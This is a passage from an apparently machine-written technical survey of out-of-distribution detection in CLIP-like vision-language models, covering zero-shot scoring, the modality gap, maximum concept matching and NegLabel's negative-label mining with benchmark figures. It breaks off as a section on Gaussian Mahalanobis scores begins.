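# Out-of-distribution detection in vision-language models through explicit distribution modelling

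## Familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a vision-language model

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of telling when an input to a machine-learning model falls outside the range its users prepared it for. An ordinary image classifier has no such check. For example, a classifier that sorts forest-camera photographs into domestic cat, red fox and roe deer has to give one of those three labels to a photograph of a lynx. It will probably choose "domestic cat", and it may well give that label a probability above 90%.

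*Resolving the identification of weak‐flying insects during flight* tested an insect classifier on species left out of its training data, one at a time. When sycamore aphids were left out, the classifier labelled 62.3% of them as English grain aphids and 20.9% as pollen beetles. Its probabilities were generally lower for a missing species than for one it had been trained on, and a detector can use that difference. But the probabilities stayed fairly high for the cabbage stem flea beetle and the English grain aphid when those were left out.

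The insect classifier used a list fixed in training, and such lists are hard to change. For camera traps, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) described adding a missing species as about as much work as training a new model. A vision-language model, which learns from images together with text, avoids this particular difficulty. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, compares an image with whatever names the user types in, so the user can add "lynx" in a second without retraining the model.

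A vision-language model can still be shown objects that are not on its list of names, because the list is finite. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP and five similar classifiers often gave such objects a listed name with high confidence. An enormous list doesn't help either. As Miller and colleagues added more names, the models got worse both at naming objects and at rejecting unknown ones. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) reports the same problem in the field. Every model in that study did worse once the list at each camera grew to all 1,096 classes in the data, because more of the candidates then looked alike.

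### What counts as in-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes and the kind of data that the user wants a detector to accept, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In work on vision-language models, an OOD input is usually an image of a class outside the accepted list, like the lynx.

Inputs can differ from the accepted data through semantic shift, where the classes are new, or covariate shift, where the same classes have a new appearance or setting, such as a red fox under infrared flash or in a drawing. (Statisticians use "covariate shift" more narrowly, for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged.) Whether a model should flag covariate shift depends on the task. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *△Energy*, want a model to flag unseen classes but still classify the infrared fox as a fox, since a forest camera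 that flagged every animal after dark would be little use. In factory inspection, however, the model should flag a scratch on a familiar part. That task is called anomaly detection and has its own literature.

The phrase "unlike the training data" has a clear meaning for a classifier trained from scratch on three kinds of animal. For CLIP, the training data could be the web data used to train the model or whatever the user supplied afterwards, and the web data are a poor standard for judging whether an input is unfamiliar. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP's training set from 400 million image-text pairs from various public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. The queries included every word that occurs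 at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The results almost certainly included captioned images of lynxes, so a lynx is familiar by this standard.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training dataset, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out, and *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) concludes that a full check for overlap with test images is not feasible. The available evidence comes from a search for duplicates by CLIP's developers, Radford and colleagues. They found no significant overlap with ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They also found a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, and this overlap raised CLIP's score.

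Researchers have therefore changed the definition of OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a survey by Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), defines an OOD sample as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of what CLIP's pre-training data contained or how well CLIP handles the image. For example, Miller and colleagues ran each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once with the correct name deleted. Each photograph is ID in the first run and OOD in the second, although the image and the model are the same.

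So "unfamiliar" here mostly means "not on the list", and a detector may have to reject an image that the model represents very well. But if the user also supplies example photographs and fits a distribution to them, what counts as familiar depends on how those photographs look as well as which classes they show. A detector fitted to daylight photographs of foxes can flag the infrared fox even though "red fox" is on the list.

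### How a CLIP-like model classifies an image

A CLIP-like model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns an input into a vector of several hundred numbers, called the input's feature. Training adjusts both networks so that matching images and texts get similar features.

One training step works as follows. The encoders take a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and produce image features $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and text features $y_1,\dots,y_N$, each divided by its own length. The dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between image $i$ and text $j$, and the batch yields an $N \times N$ table of these cosines with the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss for matching images to texts is

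$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

and training minimises the average of this and the corresponding loss for matching texts to images. The numerator rewards agreement within a pair, while the denominator penalises similarity between an image and the other 32,767 captions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. CLIP's training treated it as one more quantity to learn, starting from 0.07 and finishing at 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed.

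CLIP learns to match images with their captions, without using class labels or trying to reproduce the captions' words. Radford and colleagues first tried a captioning model, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted a caption's words without their order. Switching the simpler model to the matching task made it another four times more efficient.

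Dividing each image or text feature by its length puts it on the unit sphere, where features differ only in direction. This discards no information, because the loss depends only on cosines. The squared distance between two features on this sphere is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ranking features by closeness or by cosine gives the same order.

To classify an image, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder turns the results into features $t_1,\dots,t_K$. These serve as class centres, the vectors that stand for the classes. For an image with feature $v$, the probability of class $k$ is

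$$p_k = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(v \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

and the answer is the class with the highest cosine. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, since it needs no labelled images of the classes. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, level with an older network, ResNet-50, that had learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs. The wording makes some difference. Using the template instead of the bare name added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Some names are ambiguous on their own: ImageNet has both cranes that fly and cranes that lift.

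The formula also explains the confident mistake about the lynx. Suppose, using invented figures, that the photograph's cosine is 0.24 with "domestic cat", 0.20 with "red fox" and 0.17 with "roe deer". Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 24, 20 and 17, so the probability of "domestic cat" is $1/(1+e^{-4}+e^{-7})$, or 98%. A photograph of a cat might have a cosine of 0.30 with "domestic cat" and the same values for the other two names, giving a probability above 99.9%. The probability measures how much better "domestic cat" matches than the other names on the list, so a poor match can still get a high probability if the others are worse. If the user adds "lynx" and its cosine is 0.30, the probability of "domestic cat" for the lynx photograph drops to about 0.2%.

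Some later models, such as SigLIP, do not divide by a sum. SigLIP scores each pair of image and text separately, so its scores need not add up to one across the list. In the test by Miller and colleagues, SigLIP distinguished listed from unlisted objects only slightly better than CLIP did.

### The modality gap

A photograph of a fox and the text "a photo of a fox" land in different regions of the sphere, though they ought to be at nearly the same point. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,000 captioned photographs through CLIP and found the image features in one region and the text features in another. The average image feature and the average text feature were 0.82 apart, on a sphere where the maximum distance between two points is 2.

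That number limits how high the mean cosine can be, even for matching pairs. If the mean of the differences $x_i - y_i$ has length 0.82, their mean squared length is at least $0.82^2 \approx 0.67$, so the mean cosine of matching pairs is at most $1 - 0.67/2$, or about 0.66. CLIP still classifies well because classification depends only on the order of the cosines.

Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues trace it to the start of training, when a network with random weights already maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. Two networks produce two separate cones, which training at a low temperature then fails to merge. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed this initial separation by giving two encoders identical initial weights. They then trained the encoders on pairs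 of altered copies of the same handwritten digit. The two sets of features coincided at first but separated almost immediately when the temperature was 0.01. They argue that two encoders that share no weights can reduce the penalty in the denominator by drifting apart. The experiment is tiny compared with CLIP and doesn't rule out that initial weights contribute to the gap there, but it shows that a gap can open even when the initial weights are identical.

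Removing the gap from a trained model is difficult. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that the difference between the two averages accounts for most but not all of the separation, and reports that earlier attempts to cancel it usually made the model worse at relating images to text. Liang and colleagues had found that changing the size of the gap, sometimes by widening it, could improve classification. Mager and colleagues instead narrowed the gap during training by also contrasting images with images and texts with texts, and got better zero-shot accuracy than with the usual loss. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) finds that larger encoders mostly have smaller gaps too, though gap size did not track accuracy in that study.

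Because of the gap, a class centre computed from photographs of foxes lies in a different region from one computed from the words "red fox". A distribution fitted to image features would probably treat every class name as an outlier. A cosine that would be high between a photograph and a class name can also be ordinary between two unrelated photographs. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between arbitrary pairs of photographs in CLIP's image encoder.

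### A score and a threshold

However a detector works inside, it comes down to one number and one comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, write it as

$$G_\gamma(x) = \begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \gamma \\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the score $S(x)$ is higher for more familiar inputs and $\gamma$ is the threshold. An accepted image then gets the name of its nearest class.

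Two measures of quality recur throughout the literature. AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. (The letters stand for the area under a curve that plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves; the area equals that chance.) A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of the ID inputs, so lower is better. Here are ten invented scores from the forest camera:

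| Photographs | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Listed animals (ID) | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Unlisted animals (OOD) | 0.75, 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 |

There are 25 ways to pair an ID score with an OOD score. The ID scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 are each higher than all five OOD scores, 0.70 is higher than four of them and 0.40 is higher than three. The ID score is therefore higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. For FPR95, the threshold has to accept at least 95% of the five ID photographs, which means all five, so it can be no higher than 0.40. That threshold also accepts the OOD photographs with scores of 0.75 and 0.50, which are two of the five, so the FPR95 is 40%.

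If the lowest ID score drops from 0.40 to 0.20 and the others stay the same, AUROC falls to 20/25, or 0.80. FPR95 doubles to 80%, because the threshold has to drop to 0.20 and four of the five unlisted animals pass. The small number of photographs exaggerates this jump, but FPR95 does depend more on the least typical ID images than AUROC does.

In tests by Miller and colleagues (2024), CLIP had an AUROC of 0.797 with the probability of the top class as the score. At the threshold that kept 95% of its correct answers, only 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct. CLIP had named 31,023 photographs correctly, and the runs with the true name deleted had produced 50,000 wrong answers, so about 34,000 of those wrong answers must have passed the threshold, an FPR95 of roughly 69%. Of the five other models, CoCa did slightly worse and four did somewhat better, the best with an AUROC of 0.839.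 Raising the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were correct left each of the six models with less than 12% of its correct answers.

This test is hard because 999 names remain on the list, and many of them are closely related to the missing one. The proportion of correct answers also needs careful reading here because, unlike AUROC and FPR95, it depends on how many unknown images are in the mix. Miller and colleagues prefer it for that reason, since someone running a camera cares how many of the accepted labels are wrong.

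### Where the score comes from

The score can come from a classifier's confidence, most simply its highest class probability. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) adapted this score to CLIP as maximum concept matching, which needs only the class names. It has the same problem as in the lynx example, because the probability is relative to the list of names. When Miller and colleagues instead used the raw cosine with the best-matching name, CLIP's AUROC fell from 0.797 to 0.722. The raw cosine is noisy, and comparison with the other names removes some of the noise.

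The score can also come from a fitted distribution. The user collects features of ID images, chooses a family of distributions such as the Gaussian, and estimates its parameters from those features. The score of a new image is the logarithm of the density at its feature, and the detector flags images where the density is low. This is explicit distribution modelling, which means giving the features a stated probability distribution and using it to train or to score. It can avoid the lynx problem because the density depends on where cat features lie and how widely they spread, not on which label is the runner-up. However, the user needs example images and a family that fits their features reasonably well. If lynx features fall in the middle of the cat features, no density over those features will separate them.

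A detector can also store the features of known images and score a new image by how close its features are to their nearest neighbours in the stored set, or to the nearest class centre. Storing individual examples avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, the detector has to keep those examples, and it cannot distinguish a familiar kind of image with few stored examples from an unfamiliar one.

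Li and colleagues treat density and distance as separate families, but the border between them is thin. For a round Gaussian with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the log density at a feature $z$ is

$$\log p(z) = -\frac{\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

so ranking images by density is the same as ranking them by distance to the centre. If every class has the same spread and the score is the highest density over the classes, the density adds nothing to the distance from the nearest centre. If $\mu$ also has length one, the ranking is by cosine again. A fitted distribution earns its keep only when it captures something more, such as one class spreading wider than another or stretching in a particular direction, and each extra quantity of that kind takes examples to estimate.

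Classes seldom have equal numbers of training examples. A head class has many and a tail class has few. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, for instance, counts a species as rare when it has fewer than ten samples in a time interval. A tail class is still in-distribution, but a detector can easily mistake its images for unknown ones.

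## Detection from text: class names and negative labels

Some detectors need no example images and rely entirely on cosine similarities between an image's feature and text features. The simplest use only the accepted class names. Later ones add words for other things as alternatives to those names.

### Maximum concept matching

Maximum concept matching (MCM), the 2022 method from *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, scores an image by the highest class probability from CLIP's own classifier, but normally uses a temperature of $\tau = 1$ where CLIP uses 0.01. With $s_i$ for the image's cosine with the $i$-th of the $K$ class names, the score is the largest value of a softmax, the formula that turns cosines into probabilities:

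$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

At the higher temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal. The lynx photograph from the forest camera, which CLIP had classified as a domestic cat with a probability of 98%, now scores 34.6%, and the photograph of a real cat scores 35.9%. A threshold can still separate the two, even though they differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

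At $\tau = 1$ the formula nearly reduces to something simpler. The cosines are small and close together, so the average of their exponentials is almost the exponential of their average $\bar{s}$, and

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\, e^{\,s_{\max} - \bar{s}}$$

MCM therefore ranks images by the difference between their highest cosine and their average cosine. Subtracting the average removes anything that raises or lowers an image's cosines with all the class names at once.

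The 2022 paper also proves that, above a certain temperature, the softmax score accepts no more OOD images than the highest raw cosine does, provided that one condition holds. For every OOD image, the second-highest cosine must exceed the average of all the cosines except the highest by less than some small amount $\delta$. With values estimated from a test on 100 ImageNet classes, including $\delta \approx 0.03$, the minimum temperature came to 0.65, well below 1. But the condition is strong. An image of a lynx, scored against a list with several other wild cats, would probably break it, because the second-best name would also match well.

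The main test used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID data. The OOD images came from four collections that share no classes with ImageNet: iNaturalist (here, plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. With CLIP-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, MCM had an average AUROC of 0.908 and an FPR95 of 42.7%, compared with 0.836 and 69.1% for the highest raw cosine. With the larger CLIP-L/14, MCM had an AUROC of 0.915 and an FPR95 of 38.2%. Training a classifier on the larger model's image features raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%, but the classifier's top probability was a worse OOD score than MCM, with an AUROC of 0.857.

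Short lists of distinctive classes were much easier. When the ID classes were car models, MCM's FPR95 against the same four collections was 0.08%, but the detector only had to tell cars from plants, scenes and textures.

Two later methods, both of which rely on negative labels, have improved on these results. Lee, Chen and Wu (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached an AUROC of 0.949 and an FPR95 of 21.3%, half of MCM's, on the same test with the same CLIP-B/16, again without example images. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, report cutting FPR95 by 3.47% compared with the existing methods they tested, though they use photographs of the accepted classes to set up the detector.

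### What the softmax throws away

In CLIP, a matching image and text typically have a cosine of about 0.3, and a non-matching pair about 0.1, according to *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). So an image whose cosines with three class names are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 probably shows the first class, while one whose cosines are 0.15, 0.07 and 0.05 probably shows none of the three.

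MCM gives both images the same score. At $\tau = 1$ it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.08} + e^{-0.10}} \approx 35.4\%$$

and at $\tau = 0.01$ it is 99.96% for both. No other temperature separates them either. Every cosine of the second image is 0.15 lower, which multiplies every exponential by $e^{-0.15/\tau}$, and this factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Only the differences between cosines count.

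The sum in the denominator, which cancels, measures how well the image fits the list as a whole. At $\tau = 0.01$, the first image's sum is $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times the second's. Up to a constant, this sum is the density of an equally weighted mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions (the counterparts of round Gaussians for vectors of length one) centred on the class names. A detector that scores images by a fitted density would keep this information.

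However, putting the sum back does not help by itself. Jiang and colleagues tested its logarithm, known as the energy score, on CLIP without any training. It had an AUROC of 0.796 and an FPR95 of 82.2%, against 0.908 and 43.9% for MCM in the same comparison. As with the raw cosine, noise in the overall level of the cosines seems to outweigh the information about fit. The modality gap also makes the class names poor centres for a density over images.

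A detector could avoid this by taking its centres from images. If it has only text, it needs another way to judge whether a cosine of 0.15 is low for a particular image, and it can do this by comparing the image with words from outside the list of class names.

### Mining negative labels

A negative label is a word for something outside the accepted classes. NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, takes tens of thousands of candidate nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. The text encoder turns each candidate into a feature, and the method computes its cosine similarity with every accepted class name. It scores each candidate by the 95th percentile of those similarities, which is roughly the 50th-highest when there are 1,000 accepted names. The 10,000 candidates with the lowest scores become the negative labels.

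The percentile stops one odd class name from ruling out a good candidate, though using the highest cosine instead lowered AUROC only from 0.942 to 0.940. The mining takes a few minutes on one graphics card and uses no images. The detector then takes about a millisecond per image.

The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the accepted names:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, \tilde{e}_j)/\tau}}$$

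where $h$ is the image's feature, $e_i$ are the features of the accepted names, $\tilde{e}_j$ are those of the $M$ negative labels, and $\tau = 0.01$. Suppose the two images above both have a cosine of 0.22 with a single negative label. The share is then 99.97% for the first image and 0.09% for the second. The score would still miss a change that moved all the cosines together, including those with the negative labels. But an image of an unlisted object will usually match some negative label fairly well, so its cosines don't all fall together.

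With 10,000 words, a few will match an ID image by accident. NegLabel therefore divides them into 100 groups of 100, computes the share for each group and averages the results. If one word happens to match a fox photograph very closely, the share falls sharply in that word's group, but the average drops by only about 0.01. Grouping lowered FPR95 from 28.2% to 25.4%.

On the ImageNet test with CLIP-B/16, NegLabel's AUROC was 0.942. Its advantage was larger when the ID images looked unusual. With black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes as ID data, its AUROC was 0.936, while MCM's fell to 0.823. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the sum over all the accepted names. CLIP classifies one of their test images, a husky in a shark costume, as a great white shark, but the share stays high because sharks and huskies are both accepted names. The sum matters less on ordinary photographs.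 Without grouping, replacing it with its largest term changed AUROC only from 0.938 to 0.935.

Some of NegLabel's main result comes from the wording of its template. It uses "The nice <label>.", which did best of eight templates. With the usual "A photo of a <label>.", its AUROC drops to 0.913 and its FPR95 rises to 36.8%, so most of the AUROC gain over MCM disappears. Jiang and colleagues compared the templates on the same four collections they used for the main result. Someone with a different list of classes has no OOD images to choose a template with, and may not get the full gain.

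Choosing the words most distant from the accepted classes helped only when many words were used. The 100 most distant words were nearly useless, with an AUROC of 0.532, while 100 random words reached 0.903. The most distant words are far from everything, including the OOD images, so they seldom match anything. With 1,000 words the two methods were level, and with 10,000 the distant words reached 0.942 and the random words 0.920. Using 50,000 distant words lowered AUROC to 0.927, because the method has to add words that are closer to the accepted classes.

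Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why having many negative labels helps. They treat each label as a yes-or-no test. An ID image matches a label with probability $p_1$, and an OOD image does so with a higher probability $p_2$. If the $M$ tests are independent, the number of matches for ID images has mean $Mp_1$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{Mp_1(1-p_1)}$. For OOD images, $p_2$ replaces $p_1$. The distance between the two means grows in proportion to $M$, but the standard deviations grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. For example, if $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 2%, then 1,000 labels give an FPR95 of about 14% and 4,000 labels give about 0.04%.

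Real detectors improve much more slowly than that. The tests are not independent, because a photograph that matches one fern label will tend to match the others. Also, $p_1$ rises as the list grows to include words closer to the accepted classes. A detector that only counted the negative labels with a cosine of at least 0.25 had an AUROC of 0.781, so the counting model captures only part of what the full score does.

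### The share as a probability

The share looks like an estimate of $p(\text{ID} \mid x)$, the probability that the image belongs to an accepted class. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(y_i)\,p(x \mid y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(y_i)\,p(x \mid y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} p(\tilde{y}_j)\,p(x \mid \tilde{y}_j)}$$

where $y_i$ are the accepted classes and $\tilde{y}_j$ are the things that the negative labels stand for. The two formulas agree if $p(x \mid y)$ is proportional to $e^{\cos(h,e_y)/\tau}$, with the same constant for every label, and if all the labels are equally common. The negative labels must also cover everything unlisted that the camera might see, without describing any of the accepted classes.

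In 2022, when researchers were first adding candidate OOD names to the list of class names, *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* had already objected to reading softmax outputs as probabilities. Softmax outputs are always positive and add up to one, but that does not make them the right probabilities.

The assumption that all labels are equally common is false. With 1,000 accepted names and 10,000 negative labels, it implies a prior probability of 9% that an image is ID. Within one of NegLabel's groups, with 1,000 accepted names and 100 negative labels, the prior is 91%. Neither figure comes from an estimate of how often unlisted things appear. The assumption doesn't affect the ranking of images within a group, because changing the overall weight of the negative labels multiplies every image's odds by the same factor. But a share of 0.5 doesn't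 mean that an image is equally likely to be ID or OOD, so the user still has to set the threshold some other way.

CLIPScope follows up on NegLabel with a score that Xu and colleagues describe as Bayesian. It normalises an image's confidence by the likelihood of the class, so a match with a name that fits many images counts for less. It still needs suitable words for what lies outside the class list.

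The labels also need to match the right images. Xu and colleagues found ID images that NegLabel rejects because the mined words fit them too well. "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, matched one image better than the correct label, "triceratops". For another image, no single word scored higher than the correct name, but many weak matches, such as "yellow-banded" and "dwarf golden chinkapin", together outscored the accepted names. NegLabel chooses words that are far from the accepted names, which does not guarantee that they are far from the images.

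InterNeg addresses this by averaging the features of some photographs of each accepted class. It keeps a candidate word as a negative label only if the word is farther from every class's average than that class's own name is. This test is sensible because it compares text with images, as the detector does in use. However, the detector now needs photographs as well as class names. InterNeg also creates negative labels from the images it receives during use.

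NegLabel's most demanding assumption is that its word list covers everything outside the accepted classes. A fitted distribution, by contrast, describes only the accepted classes. Because the mining favours distant words, the list has few words close to the accepted classes, where mistakes are most likely. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) also argues that heuristic mining samples negatives from an unreliable distribution, and proposes a correction for the resulting bias.

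### Other ways to describe the unknown

If the user knows which unlisted things to expect, the simplest approach is to name them. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan proposed this method, called outlier label exposure, in 2021. For a forest camera, the user might add "lynx", "wolf" and "hiker". Jiang and colleagues applied the method to the ImageNet test, using the true names of all the OOD classes. The AUROC was poor at $\tau = 1$ (0.849) but reached 0.969 at $\tau = 0.01$.

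When such knowledge is unavailable, a language model can suggest classes. EOE prompts one for likely unlisted classes that resemble the accepted ones. *NegAS* (2026), which deals with detecting objects within an image, also gets its candidates from a language model. It scores each candidate by its lowest cosine similarity to any accepted name and keeps the candidates with the lowest scores. As described, this rule only requires a candidate to be far from one accepted name. If the accepted names include "red fox" and "lorry", "coyote" could pass because it is unlike "lorry".

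An earlier method, ZOC, generates a caption for each test image and uses its words as candidate labels. This works badly with a long list of specific classes. The caption for a photograph of an Alaskan malamute may contain "dog" rather than the breed, and "dog" then competes with the correct name. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt ZOC with newer models and used ChatGPT to filter out these near-synonyms, but the rebuilt version still had an FPR95 of 85.2% on the ImageNet test.

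Other methods train the model to represent "not a fox" directly. CLIPN trains a second text encoder on additional images and captions so that it can handle prompts containing "no". LSN and NegPrompt learn negative prompts from photographs of the accepted classes. These prompts can stay close in meaning to the accepted classes, unlike words mined for their distance from them. However, the user has to supply the photographs or the extra training data.

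Lee and colleagues still mine WordNet but compare its words with different text features. A language model groups the accepted classes into broader superclasses and writes short descriptions of a typical background for each. The method subtracts the background's text feature from the superclass's, then looks for words that are distant from the result. For example, it might subtract "dense green forest" from "wild cats" so that the result represents the animals more than the trees. With superclasses alone, FPR95 was 26.4%, slightly worse than NegLabel, but subtracting the backgrounds lowered it to 21.3%.

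The following figures are averages over the four OOD collections, with ImageNet as ID data and CLIP-B/16 as the model:

| Method | Needed besides the class names | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZOC, as rebuilt by Jiang and colleagues | A caption for each image | 0.818 | 85.2% |
| MCM | Nothing | 0.908 | 42.7% |
| LSN | 64 photographs per class | 0.930 | 30.2% |
| CLIPN | Extra images and captions for training | 0.931 | 31.1% |
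| NegLabel | WordNet | 0.942 | 25.4% |
| NegPrompt | 16 photographs per class | 0.948 | 23.0% |
| Superclasses and backgrounds | WordNet and a language model | 0.949 | 21.3% |
| Outlier label exposure | The true names of the OOD classes | 0.969 | 14.7% |

Mined words do about as well here as prompts learned from photographs, partly because the test's plants, scenes and textures are mostly very different from ImageNet's classes.

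### When the unknown is close to the list

A lynx among cats and foxes is a near-OOD image: its class is unlisted but closely related to listed ones. A fern would be far-OOD. Lee and colleagues found that NegLabel, when ImageNet supplies the accepted classes, leaves WordNet's animal and food words out of the candidates, because so many ImageNet classes are animals or food. They tested what happens when those words go back in. The table gives AUROC on the four collections from the main test and on near-OOD images:

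| Words mined by distance from | Candidates | Main test | Near-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class names | No animal or food words | 0.943 | 0.739 |
| Class names | All words | 0.934 | 0.808 |
| Superclasses minus backgrounds | No animal or food words | 0.955 | 0.725 |
| Superclasses minus backgrounds | All words | 0.949 | 0.810 |

Leaving out the animal and food words raises AUROC by less than 0.01 on the main test but lowers it by 0.07 to 0.085 on near-OOD images. At the forest camera, the same filter would remove every word that could identify a lynx. The table also shows that the language model contributes very little to near-OOD detection. With all the words available, its superclasses and backgrounds raise AUROC only from 0.808 to 0.810, so nearly all of the improvement over NegLabel comes from dropping the filter.

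Near-OOD detection remains difficult. Lee and colleagues also tested on a harder benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, in a version where the ID images include familiar classes with an altered appearance. On the near-OOD part, MCM had an FPR95 of 94.7%, meaning it accepted nearly all OOD images. NegLabel had 77.0%. Lee and colleagues' method, which uses superclasses and backgrounds, had 66.5%, so it still accepted about two in three OOD images. On the far-OOD part, it was slightly worse than NegLabel, with an AUROC of 0.930 against 0.935.

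It is less clear whether NegLabel improves on MCM when the list is short. Jiang and colleagues tested both on a set of 10 ImageNet classes and a set of 20 similar ones, using each in turn as the ID data, and NegLabel did better both times. With the 20 classes as ID data, its FPR95 was 4.6% and MCM's was 13.0%. When Lee and colleagues ran the same pair of tests, NegLabel's FPR95 with the 20 classes as ID data was 8.5% and MCM's was 9.5%, but MCM had a slightly higher AUROC in both tests. All the AUROCs were above 0.98, so small differences in set-up may be enough to change which method scores higher.

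### Whether the negative labels give away the answers

A list of 10,000 words from a large dictionary may well contain the names of the test's OOD classes. If it does, NegLabel may be recognising classes whose names it was given, and its test score would be weak evidence that it can detect unknown classes in general.

The results with the true OOD names allow a partial check. These are the FPR95 figures that Jiang and colleagues report for each collection:

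| OOD collection | MCM | Mined words | True OOD names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist | 32.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| SUN | 38.8% | 20.5% | 7.1% |
| Places | 46.2% | 35.6% | 25.3% |
| Textures | 58.5% | 43.6% | 24.9% |

On iNaturalist, the mined words did almost as well as the true class names. Several of the mined words that Xu and colleagues quote are plant names, so the vocabulary suits that dataset. On the other three datasets, the true names did much better, so the mined words must have described those classes less well.

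Jiang and colleagues reply that a broad vocabulary is fair as long as it is large enough, just as researchers accept zero-shot tests of CLIP although its pre-training data may have included similar images. They add that a developer who expects certain unknown classes can include their names. Both points are reasonable for someone who wants a working detector, since anyone can use a dictionary and nobody has to remove a word such as "lynx" from it.

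The experiments with random words also count against the strongest version of the objection. A hundred random WordNet words can include few of the test's class names, yet using them lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist to 20.1%, compared with 32.2% for MCM. An approximate match is evidently enough for part of the gain. Averaged over the four collections, however, FPR95 with those words was 45.0%, slightly worse than MCM's.

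Performance depends on the vocabulary from which the negative labels are mined. When Jiang and colleagues replaced WordNet with 70,000 titles from the English Wikipedia and mined 10,000 negative labels in the usual way, AUROC fell to 0.882, below MCM, and FPR95 on Textures reached 86.7%. A general English word list did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.928, but still fell short of WordNet. So a vocabulary needs to be more than large; it must also contain words for the kinds of things the detector encounters.

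A more direct experiment would delete the OOD classes' names and their close synonyms from WordNet before mining, but Jiang and colleagues do not report one. Until someone does, NegLabel's figures are best taken as estimates for OOD inputs that have a WordNet entry. They may be a fair guide to how well it detects a lynx, but probably not a newly discovered beetle or a smear on the lens.

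## Gaussian models of image features

NegLabel and similar methods need words for things outside the accepted classes. A user with labelled images can instead model the accepted classes directly by fitting one Gaussian to each class's image features. The modality gap is not a problem here because the detector compares images only with other images.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, designed the usual version of this detector for ordinary image classifiers, three years before CLIP. The user runs $N$ labelled ID images through the encoder, which produces a feature $z_i$ for each, and averages the features of each class to get its class mean $\mu_c$. Subtracting from every feature the mean of its own class $y_i$ leaves $N$ deviations, which together give one covariance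 for all the classes:

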